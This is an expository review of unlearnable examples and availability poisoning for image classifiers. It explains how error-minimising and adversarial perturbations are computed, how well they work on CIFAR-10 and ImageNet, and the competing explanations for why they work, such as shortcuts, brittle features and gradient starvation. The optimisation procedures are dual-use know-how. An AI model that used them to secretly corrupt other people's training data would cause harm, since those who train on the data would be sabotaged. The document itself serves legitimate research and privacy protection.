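# How and why data poisoning and unlearnable examples impair the training of deep networks

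## What unlearnable data are and what has to be explained

An unlearnable dataset is a set of training data, nearly always labelled images, that someone has altered too slightly to notice, so that a neural network trained on it does badly on ordinary images. The labels are left unchanged. Huang, Ma and colleagues proposed the technique in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) to protect people whose photographs end up in the training data of commercial models without their consent. Other papers use the terms "availability attacks", "generalisation attacks" or "delusive attacks" for much the same thing.

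Unlearnable data can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a widely used network, on each of nine differently made unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean test accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unseen, unperturbed images, fell from 94.45% with ordinary training to between 9.95% and 24.17%. Guessing would give 10%. Training on images with random noise barely lowered accuracy (94.11%), so noise alone does not explain the drop.

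Training on unlearnable data still appears to go well. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) tested a network trained on images with error-minimising noise, which is optimised to make the training loss small. The network classified 99.99% of perturbed validation images correctly, but only 10.02% of clean ones. It had learned a rule that works on new images, provided that they are perturbed too, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network memorises its training images and fails on new ones. In adversarial poisoning, the training images are altered to fool an already trained network. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, observed that networks trained on such images cannot classify even the clean originals of those images.

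The collapse also occurs on datasets other than CIFAR-10. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that ResNet-18's accuracy falls from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. Four other architectures performed about as badly. However, most of the evidence comes from small image benchmarks and from networks trained from scratch.

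### How a network learns to classify images

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers and must return one of ten labels. Its answer depends on its parameters, millions of adjustable numbers that start at random values.

Training adjusts the parameters so as to make a loss small. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label: zero for a fully confident correct answer, about 2.3 for a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. With $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, training on images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ looks for

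$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Training adjusts a network's parameters using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. It computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves each parameter a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Once the loss on an image is close to zero, its gradient is also close to zero, and the image hardly changes the network.

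All the network's layers but the last turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer computes each of the ten class scores as a weighted sum of these features, with a different set of weights for each class. Some features are semantic, meaning that they respond to properties, such as the outline of a wing, that also predict the class of unperturbed images. A network can contain a useful feature but give it almost no weight in the last layer.

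The loss depends only on whether the network outputs the right label, so a faint pattern that appears in every training image labelled "ship" can lower it just as well as the shape of a hull.

### What the data owner can do

A data owner perturbs images before releasing them, and a trainer collects the images and trains a network on them. Papers differ on which of the two they call the attacker. *CUDA* (2023) uses the term for the party that perturbs the data, while Liu and colleagues use it for the party that trains on the data without permission.

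The data owner cannot change the images after releasing them, and does not know the trainer's architecture, starting parameters or training procedure. Most methods therefore compute the perturbations on a surrogate model, a network the owner trains as a stand-in, and rely on the effect carrying over to the trainer's model. The trainer has the perturbed images and their labels, but not the clean originals or the perturbations. If the trainer holds out part of the collected data to check progress, those images are also perturbed, so the model gets an excellent score on them.

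In experiments, the data owner can usually perturb every training image. This is a strong assumption, because mixing in a modest share of clean images restores much of the accuracy. Huang and colleagues made the weaker assumption that the data owner controls only their own portion of someone else's training set. Fowl and colleagues had in mind a social media company that can alter all its users' pictures before anyone scrapes them.

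A budget limits the size of the perturbation $\delta_i$ added to each image $x_i$. The standard budget is $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255$, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Researchers took this figure from work on adversarial examples, where changes of this size are treated as imperceptible. The size of the budget strongly affects the results. With adversarial poisoning, Fowl and colleagues measured a clean test accuracy of 40.14% at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255 it was 6.25%, which is worse than random guessing. A few methods limit the perturbation's overall length instead of its largest entry, or set no limit, so accuracies from different methods are not always directly comparable.

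Perturbations can be class-wise or sample-wise. Class-wise noise adds the same perturbation to every image of a class, so CIFAR-10 needs ten perturbations. Sample-wise noise uses a separate perturbation for each image, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000. Huang and colleagues found that random noise barely harms a network when it is drawn afresh for each image, but stops the network from generalising when it is drawn once per class. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports a final clean test accuracy of 11.64% under class-wise random noise. This noise does its damage without being optimised, because it is correlated with the label.

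### The two-level objective

The data owner's aim has a compact statement, on which most of the literature agrees:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\, y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The left-hand part is the search for perturbations, within the budget $\varepsilon$, that maximise the trained network's expected loss on clean images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training is nested inside this search because the trained network depends on the perturbations.

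The nested form goes back to work on simpler learners. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) posed it for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can. They added one crafted point to the training data and moved it to raise the retrained classifier's loss on separate validation data. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem whose solution can be computed exactly and shifts smoothly as the added point moves. Biggio and colleagues could therefore calculate which direction to push the point, take a small step, retrain, and repeat until the loss stopped rising. In their example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

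Deep networks have no such formula. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) points out that attacks built on the formula work against a limited class of learners that excludes neural networks. Fowl and colleagues explain that improving the perturbations of a deep network's training set by one gradient step would require unrolling the entire training run and differentiating back through it. A run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images, the setting in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, comes to about 39,000 parameter updates. Differentiating through them would yield a single adjustment to some 154 million colour values, and the run would then have to start over. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that two-level problems are NP-hard even with a linear upper level and a quadratic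 lower one, so no efficient general method is known.

*MetaPoison* (2020), which has the narrower aim of causing chosen errors, uses an approximation that unrolls only a few training steps at a time. One danger, shown in the paper's experiments, is that perturbations fitted to a single surrogate network at one point in its training fail to steer a network that starts from fresh random parameters.

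Other methods replace the objective with an easier one. Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on the training images, while adversarial poisoning raises a trained surrogate's loss on them. These aims are opposites and neither includes clean test accuracy, yet both methods greatly reduce it. This shared effect needs explaining, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started from it in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asking what the perturbations have in common.

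### Other kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning covers several attacks with different aims, and findings about one need not hold for another.

A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small pattern, in some training images. The trained network behaves normally on clean images and fails only when the trigger appears. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as data protection because they leave the network's accuracy on clean images intact. Yu and colleagues add that a backdoor trigger recurs across many images, while the more advanced unlearnable datasets use a different perturbation for each image.

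Attacks on single test images are meant to make the network misclassify one or a few chosen images without affecting its general performance, whereas unlearnable data are meant to worsen its performance on all unseen images.

Mislabelled data are more similar to unlearnable data. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes label-flip attacks on support vector machines, in which an adversary changes labels in the training set. In an unlearnable dataset, however, a human inspector would judge every label correct. It is less clear whether the labels are also correct for the data as the network processes them, and according to one proposed explanation they are not.

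### Three ways to fail

Suppose a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data scores 11% on clean test images. There are three ways this could happen. The network may never have learned semantic features, because training lowered the loss another way first. It may have learned them early, only for later training to overwrite them. Or it may still have them at the end of training, but its last layer relies on other features.

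The change in clean accuracy during training narrows the possible explanations a little. Under class-wise random noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw it rise to 66.58% before falling to a final 11.64%. The network must have had some semantic features when it reached 66.58%, so a failure to learn them cannot fully explain the low final accuracy, at least on this dataset. Later training may have overwritten these features, or the last layer, which also changes during training, may have stopped using them. Telling these apart requires freezing the features and fitting a new last layer on a few clean images, a procedure called deep feature reweighting. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) applied it to networks trained on eleven unlearnable datasets.

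Whether semantic features survive matters to the data owner as well as to the theorist, because if they do, the trainer has a network that has learned from the protected pictures and needs only a small repair. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models or removing it, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn that low accuracy describes only a network's present state, and that a slight change to its parameters may bring the knowledge back.

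### The proposed explanations

Researchers have proposed at least eight explanations. Some are compatible with each other, and several were devised for one kind of perturbation and only later extended to the rest.

- Huang and colleagues hold that error-minimising noise brings the loss on an image so close to zero that nothing remains for the network to learn from it.
- For adversarial poisoning, Fowl and colleagues propose that the perturbations contain real features of other classes, so that training on them resembles training on mislabelled images.
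- According to Yu and colleagues, the perturbations act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not on clean test data, and networks take it because the perturbations are almost linearly separable, which is to say that a linear classifier can sort them into their classes.
- Autoregressive noise, in which each pixel is a fixed linear function of its neighbours with a different rule for each class, has an explanation of its own: convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, respond readily to patterns of this sort.
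- Liu and colleagues argue that training on unlearnable data makes a deep network behave more like a linear model, which reduces its capacity to learn meaningful features.
- In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* the cause is a loss of mutual information (how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another) between the features that a network computes from clean images and those it computes from their perturbed versions.
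- Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, look to the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters, and suggest that unlearnable data keep most parameters in flat regions where an update barely changes the loss.
- *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* puts forward the view that networks do learn generalisable features from many of these datasets, and that low test accuracy hides them because the last layer does not put them to use.

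## Perturbations found by optimisation, and the reasons given for them

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published four methods for computing perturbations that later papers use as standard baselines. Two, DeepConfuse and neural tangent generalisation attacks, approximate the two-level objective. The other two, error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning, replace it with simpler objectives and did more damage in the published comparisons. Their inventors gave conflicting explanations of why the methods work.

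### Approximating the two-level objective

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) introduced DeepConfuse in *Learning to Confuse*. They trained a second network, a generator $g_\xi$ with parameters $\xi$, to take a clean image and output a perturbation within the budget, so they did not optimise a separate perturbation for every image.

The generator learns in rounds. In each round a classifier starts from random parameters and trains on perturbed images, and the program stores its parameters $\theta_i$ at every step. The program then replays the run. At each stored point it computes the classifier's next step on the perturbed images,

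$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),\, y\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and adjusts the generator so that a classifier with parameters $\theta'$ has a higher loss on the clean image $x$. This requires differentiating through one training step at a time instead of through the whole run. It is still slow. Feng and colleagues allowed 500 rounds, and Fowl and colleagues put the cost at five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

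On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, with a perturbation budget almost ten times as large. Feng and colleagues then gave the trained classifiers the perturbations alone. On CIFAR-10, the classifier predicted the class of the original image 78.57% of the time for training images and 72.98% for test images. They concluded that the network overfits to the noise, an early form of the shortcut explanation. They guessed that linear behaviour inside deep networks makes this possible, an early form of the linearisation explanation.

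Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, computed perturbations without training a network. They used the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks change during training, to estimate what such a network would predict after training on the perturbed data and to calculate how each perturbation affects that estimate. They report that accuracy fell from 92% to 33% on CIFAR-10, and from 99% to 72% on a two-class subset of ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that several newer methods protect data better.

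### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues dropped clean test loss from the objective. Their method looks for perturbations, and for parameters of a surrogate model, that both make the training loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Huang and colleagues deliberately used an inner minimum in this formula, so the perturbations lower the network's loss. Replacing it with a maximum would give the formula for adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered at each step to raise its loss.

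For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure repeats three operations:

1. Train a ResNet-18 surrogate, which starts from random parameters, for ten steps on perturbed images.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through the whole training set, improving each image's perturbation in 20 small steps.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed training set, and stop once it is below 1%.

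Each of the 20 steps in the second operation has the form

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x'_t), y)\big).$$

Every colour value moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips the result back into the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to a tenth of the budget, so a value can cross its whole permitted range in 20 steps.

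Ten steps of surrogate training are a small fraction of one pass over CIFAR-10, which takes about 390 steps in batches of 128. Huang and colleagues say that the number of steps has to be limited for the noise to be effective. This is probably because training the surrogate and optimising the perturbations both lower the same loss, so a surrogate that had already learned to recognise the photographs would leave little loss for the perturbations to remove.

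Class-wise noise is faster to generate. The program keeps one perturbation per class and updates it by a single step for each image it processes. It uses a fifth of the training data and stops when the error rate reaches 10%. This takes about 10% of the time of an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise.

A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 19.93% clean test accuracy with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, compared with about 95% when trained on clean data. The sample-wise noise also lowered accuracy for architectures other than the surrogate's, to 18.89% for ResNet-50 and 20.25% for DenseNet-121, although the older VGG-11 reached 29.00%.

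Huang and colleagues explain the two forms differently. Class-wise noise is clearly correlated with the label, and the network learns that correlation instead of the image content. They saw no such correlation in sample-wise noise, since every image has its own perturbation. For this form, they argue that a network learns mostly from examples whose loss is normal or high, so an image with almost no loss leaves it "nothing" to learn.

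The argument that a loss close to zero leaves the network nothing to learn cannot be literally right, because the loss is that low only for the surrogate at the end of the procedure. The trainer's network starts from different random parameters, where its loss is high and its gradient large, and it has to learn something before the loss comes down. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that what it learns also applies to new perturbed images. A weaker version of the argument holds, because once the network has learned to predict the label from the perturbation, the loss is close to zero and little gradient is left to teach it anything about the picture. Elsewhere in their paper, Huang and colleagues describe their goal in these terms, as tricking the model into learning a strong correlation between the noise and the labels.

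The reasoning about low loss has still been useful. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) used it to design robust error-minimising noise, which also minimises the loss during adversarial training.

### Adversarial poisoning

Fowl and colleagues started from a surrogate trained on clean data. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes, fixed its parameters at $\theta^*$, and computed adversarial examples against it, meaning images altered slightly so that a trained network misclassifies them. The untargeted form raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label:

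$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The targeted form lowers its loss on a chosen wrong label:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(y_i)\big).$$

Here $g$ assigns each class a different class as its target. On CIFAR-10 it shifted every class three places along the list, so the surrogate classified perturbed cats as frogs and perturbed frogs as trucks. In both forms, the data owner releases each image with its original label. Because the surrogate is fixed, the owner can perturb each image separately as it arrives, whereas generating error-minimising noise requires the whole training set at once.

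Huang and colleagues had already tried the untargeted form of this objective with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and found that sample-wise noise of this kind does not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues took 250 steps. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 reached 16.53% when the noise was optimised for 50 steps, 9.87% for 100 and 6.25% for 250. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers' results to the number of steps.

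The two set-ups also differed in that Fowl and colleagues applied data augmentation (random changes such as those used in ordinary training) while they computed the perturbations. This seems to matter little, because a variant with another optimiser and no augmentation still gave 6.96% accuracy. The kind of attack matters much more, and an attack designed to fool a trained network evidently does not always ruin the training of a new one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, left a ResNet-18 with 76.35% accuracy, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, left it with 48.40%.

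On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the targeted form reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted form reduced it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted perturbations push most images towards a small number of classes. Such perturbations would barely help to tell the classes apart, so a network trained on them would ignore them. The untargeted form is also unstable on CIFAR-10, where some sets of perturbations do much less damage than others, and its 6.25% comes from one of the more damaging sets. The targeted form gave 7.25%, but at half the perturbation budget it was clearly stronger, reducing accuracy to 23.79% compared with 40.14% for the untargeted form.

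### Brittle features and the relabelling experiment

Fowl and colleagues attribute the damage to features in the perturbations. When an attack makes the surrogate classify an image of a cat as a frog, they argue, it adds real features of frogs, though not ones that people can see. The image is still labelled "cat", so the new network learns to associate frog features with cats and then classifies clean images of frogs as cats.

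This explanation depends on an earlier result. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

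$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust, or brittle. It helps predict the class of ordinary images, but a change to the image too small to see can reverse it.

To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image until a normally trained network assigned it to that class. They then changed the image's label to the target class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since a picture that is plainly a dog may be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

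When they drew the targets at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, against 95.3% for a network trained on clean data. The visible content of the images had almost no relation to the labels, so it could hardly have helped. The network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unperturbed images.

A harder version of the experiment gave every class a fixed target. If all dogs have the label "cat", the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" perfectly in training, so a network that relied only on shape would get nearly everything wrong at test time. Accuracy was still 43.7%, and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet, so the network had learned brittle features of the target class even though an obvious visible feature was available. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment and reaches the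 same conclusion.

Not every adversarial example contains features that generalise, however. Ilyas and colleagues mention work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of parameters rather than any feature of the data. The perturbations in adversarial poisoning may therefore not contain real features, and Fowl and colleagues tested in several ways whether they do.

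They first gave the poisoned images the labels that the surrogate assigned to them. A ResNet-18 trained on these relabelled images reached 78.98% accuracy, up from 6.25% with the original labels. It reached 75.69% when they used the surrogate's class probabilities as labels instead. The images were the same in every case, so the low accuracy with the original labels cannot be due to the images being too strange to learn from.

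The relabelled data could also help because the surrogate's labels might carry information about where it draws the boundaries between classes, whatever the images show. To check this, Fowl and colleagues labelled photographs of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 classes the surrogate predicted, then trained a network on them. It scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10. The labels evidently carry some information about the surrogate's boundaries, but not nearly enough to explain the score of 78.98%.

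The most specific evidence comes from the network's errors. With the targeted form of the attack, a poisoned network should confuse the particular pairs of classes that the data owner chose. Fowl and colleagues found that the wrong answers on clean test images do follow this pattern.

A further experiment removed all pictures of cats from the relabelled training set. The network could still recognise clean cats, although the only images it had seen with the label "cat" were aeroplanes perturbed towards that class. It also tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, because the frogs in its training set had been perturbed towards trucks and relabelled as trucks. The network had thus learned to associate both the visible features of frogs and the brittle features of trucks with the label "truck". This is relevant to whether poisoned networks contain semantic features, although the labels here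 were not the ones a trainer would have.

### How the methods compare

Yu and colleagues compared the four methods with ResNet-18 as the trainer's network. The table gives their results for clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, next to the values from Fowl and colleagues' comparison and from the paper that introduced each method.

| Training data | Yu and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues | Original paper |
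|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.69 | 94.56 | |
| Neural tangent attack | 33.29 | not included | 33 |
| DeepConfuse | 28.77 | 31.10 | 28.77 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 19.93 | 19.85 | 19.93 |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The methods that approximate the data owner's real aim are the weakest. Both approximations are rough, so this does not mean the aim is wrong.

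Three of the figures in Yu and colleagues' comparison match the original papers to the second decimal, so they were probably copied rather than measured afresh. This makes the DeepConfuse figure hard to compare with the others, because Feng and colleagues obtained their 28.77% with a small five-layer convolutional network that reached only 77.28% on clean data. The two comparisons also report very different figures (48.07% and 84.24%) for TensorClog, a method by Shen, Zhu and Ma that tries to make the trainer's gradients vanish.

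Measurements from 2026 show a similarly large effect, though the exact figures differ. With ordinary flips and crops of the training images, Liu and colleagues obtained 24.82% accuracy for error-minimising noise and 91.45% for clean data. Without flips and crops, the accuracies were 21.43% and 83.93%. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports similarly low accuracies. The same method can vary by about five points between papers, so differences of that size are too small to rank methods by. The gap between any of these methods and clean training is many times larger.

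### Testing the two explanations

If a network failed because it could learn nothing from low-loss images, adversarial examples, which raise the surrogate's loss, should be excellent training data. Huang and colleagues expected roughly this, and their 20-step experiment seemed to support it, but the 250-step result contradicts it. Low loss therefore cannot be the general explanation for the failure, though it could still partly explain why error-minimising noise impairs training.

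TensorClog also counts against this explanation, but only weakly. It tries to make gradients vanish directly, and it did less damage than error-minimising noise in both comparisons. However, its results were as far apart as 48% and 84%, so we cannot tell how well it was working.

The evidence for brittle features is better, at least for adversarial poisoning. If the perturbations were unrelated to any natural class, a network that had learned only the perturbations would have no basis for classifying clean images. Its accuracy should then be close to the 10% expected from random guessing, typically within about 0.3 points on a test set of this size. Adversarial poisoning gave 6.25%, and the targeted form gave between 6.22% and 7.25% on all five architectures that Fowl and colleagues tried. To be wrong this often, a network has to respond to the real class of the image and connect it with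 the wrong label.

DeepConfuse had a more extreme effect, reducing the classifier's test accuracy on MNIST to 0.25%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. When Feng and colleagues designed the perturbations to make the classifier mistake each digit for the next one, it did so for 79.7% of test images.

An accuracy below chance is not proof by itself. A network trained on a meaningless pattern still gives some answer for each clean image, and its answers could happen to be worse than random. The matching pattern of errors and the recovery after relabelling are harder to explain away. There is also support from a variant in which Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, which relies much less on brittle features. Its perturbations left a new ResNet-18 with 81.79% accuracy. (An adversarially trained network is also harder to fool, so these perturbations may simply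 have been weaker.)

However, brittle features of the wrong class do not explain error-minimising noise. That noise lowers the loss on the correct label, so any real features it contained should belong to the correct class, and learning them should help on clean images. The network might come to depend on these features at a strength that clean images never reach, but neither paper tests this. It seems more likely that the noise contains few natural features. Its surrogate trains only briefly between updates, and on images that already contain the noise, so it has little opportunity to learn what the classes look like. The accuracies fit this reading, since 19.93% in the original paper and 24.82% in the 2026 measurement are above chance and show no sign of systematic mislabelling.

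The two methods may still share a mechanism. Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations from both are almost linearly separable, and a pattern can be easy to learn whether or not it also occurs in natural images of another class. In both cases the trainer's network also fits its training data. Fowl and colleagues measured 99.99% training accuracy on the poisoned images. By that stage the loss on nearly every training image is small, even if it was large for the surrogate, so little gradient is left to train the network to recognise the picture.

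## Theory of why an easy feature stops a network learning others

Once a network has learned the perturbation, little gradient is left for learning the image itself. Researchers described this mechanism, called gradient starvation, before anyone applied it to unlearnable data. A related term, simplicity bias, refers to networks' tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Both ideas explain why clean test accuracy should fall, but not why it often falls to chance.

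### A worked example

Consider a linear model that separates two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each training image has a perturbation feature $x_1$ and a semantic feature $x_2$, and the model gives the image the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The margin is $m=y(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$. It is positive when the sign of the score matches the label, and large when the model is both right and confident. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is the two-class version of cross-entropy. A gradient step changes the semantic feature's weight in proportion to

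$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\log(1+e^{-m}) = \frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The numerator measures how well the semantic feature agrees with the label. The denominator depends only on the margin $m$, whichever feature produced it. At $m=0$, where training starts, the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5. At $m=5$ it is about 0.0067, so the model learns the semantic feature about 75 times more slowly than at the start, even though the feature is just as informative.

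Suppose $yx_1=5$ and $yx_2=1$ for every training image, and both weights start at zero. Every step then moves $w_1$ five times as far as $w_2$, so the semantic feature contributes only 1/26 of the margin. When the margin reaches 5, the semantic feature contributes 0.19 of it, compared with 1.65 after the same training time on images without the perturbation. Longer training hardly helps, because doubling the training time from that point adds only about 0.7 to the whole margin.

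However, the model in this example would still do well on clean images, because the weight $w_2$ is small but has the correct sign. Without the perturbation, a clean image gets a score of 0.19 with the correct sign, and only the sign matters for accuracy.

Real images also vary along the direction of the perturbation, and the weight $w_1$ is large, so this variation adds noise to the score. If the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a fifth of the perturbation's size, and we ignore any effect it has on training, the model classifies about 58% of clean images correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

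Many poisoned networks do worse than this, scoring at or below chance. The example also cannot reproduce the rise and later collapse of clean accuracy under class-wise random noise, because $w_2$ never shrinks. Deep networks must therefore involve some mechanism that the example leaves out.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". The paper analyses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In its model, every example of a class contains a common feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. The update for the rare feature has a denominator like the one above, which grows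 as the network learns the common feature.

They proved a limit on how confident the network can become about the rare feature. Suppose that training stops once the network assigns a probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the correct class for every example of that class. For an input that contains only the rare feature, the network's probability for the correct class is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

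If a tenth of the examples contain the rare feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%, which is still on the correct side of 50%, as in the worked example. The proof also needs strong assumptions, including that each hidden unit responds to only one class at the start of training.

The experiment by Tachet des Combes and colleagues resembles data poisoning more closely than their theorem does. They made all the dogs in a set of photographs brighter and all the cats darker, which is a visible class-wise perturbation. A deep network trained on these photographs classified every modified test image correctly, but only 43.2% of untouched ones. They attribute this to frequency, because the brightness cue occurs in every picture, while details such as whiskers are rarer. But brightness is also a very simple cue, and the experiment does not show whether its frequency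 or its simplicity caused the result.

In an unlearnable dataset the perturbation and the picture's content are both present in every image, so the strength of a feature may matter more than its frequency. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed the effect of strength. They approximated a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters, and split what it can learn into orthogonal features, each with a strength $s_j$. With $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to feature $j$, they say that feature 1 starves feature 2 when

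$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)}<0,$$

so that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. They proved that this happens for two classes and two features when feature 1 is the stronger, the examples mix the features slightly, and training uses cross-entropy. Starvation in this sense is a weaker response to a feature, not the absence of one.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

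If a vanishing gradient stops the network from learning other features, keeping the gradient from vanishing should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, a penalty on the square of the network's outputs that discourages extreme confidence. Their dataset contained handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network with the penalty still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes. However, the researchers had access to the test data when they chose the settings for all the methods.

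### Simplicity bias

The theory of gradient starvation takes the strength of each feature as given. Research on simplicity bias examines which features a network learns first, and offers an explanation of how another feature can remain completely unused.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that is −1 for one class and +1 for the other needs one piece. A "3-slab" feature, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, needs two.

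One proven theorem covers data with a simple feature and a 3-slab feature, each perfectly predictive, along with many coordinates of pure noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains with the hinge loss, which becomes exactly zero once the margin reaches a fixed value. After a constant number of gradient steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. Its weights on the simple feature are then roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and the 3-slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

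This outcome is more extreme than in the worked example, where the semantic weight was small but had the correct sign. If −1 and +1 are equally common, the 3-slab feature averages zero in both classes, so no single weight on it separates them. A network has to combine several hidden units to use it, and learning the simple feature removes the loss before that happens. Weights that stay near their random initial values contain no information about the class, so a network left with only such features would perform at chance.

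This probably doesn't describe photographs. In Zhu and colleagues' *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, a linear model correctly classified 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so even a linear classifier can learn some semantic information. The theorem doesn't explain why a network would fail to learn that information.

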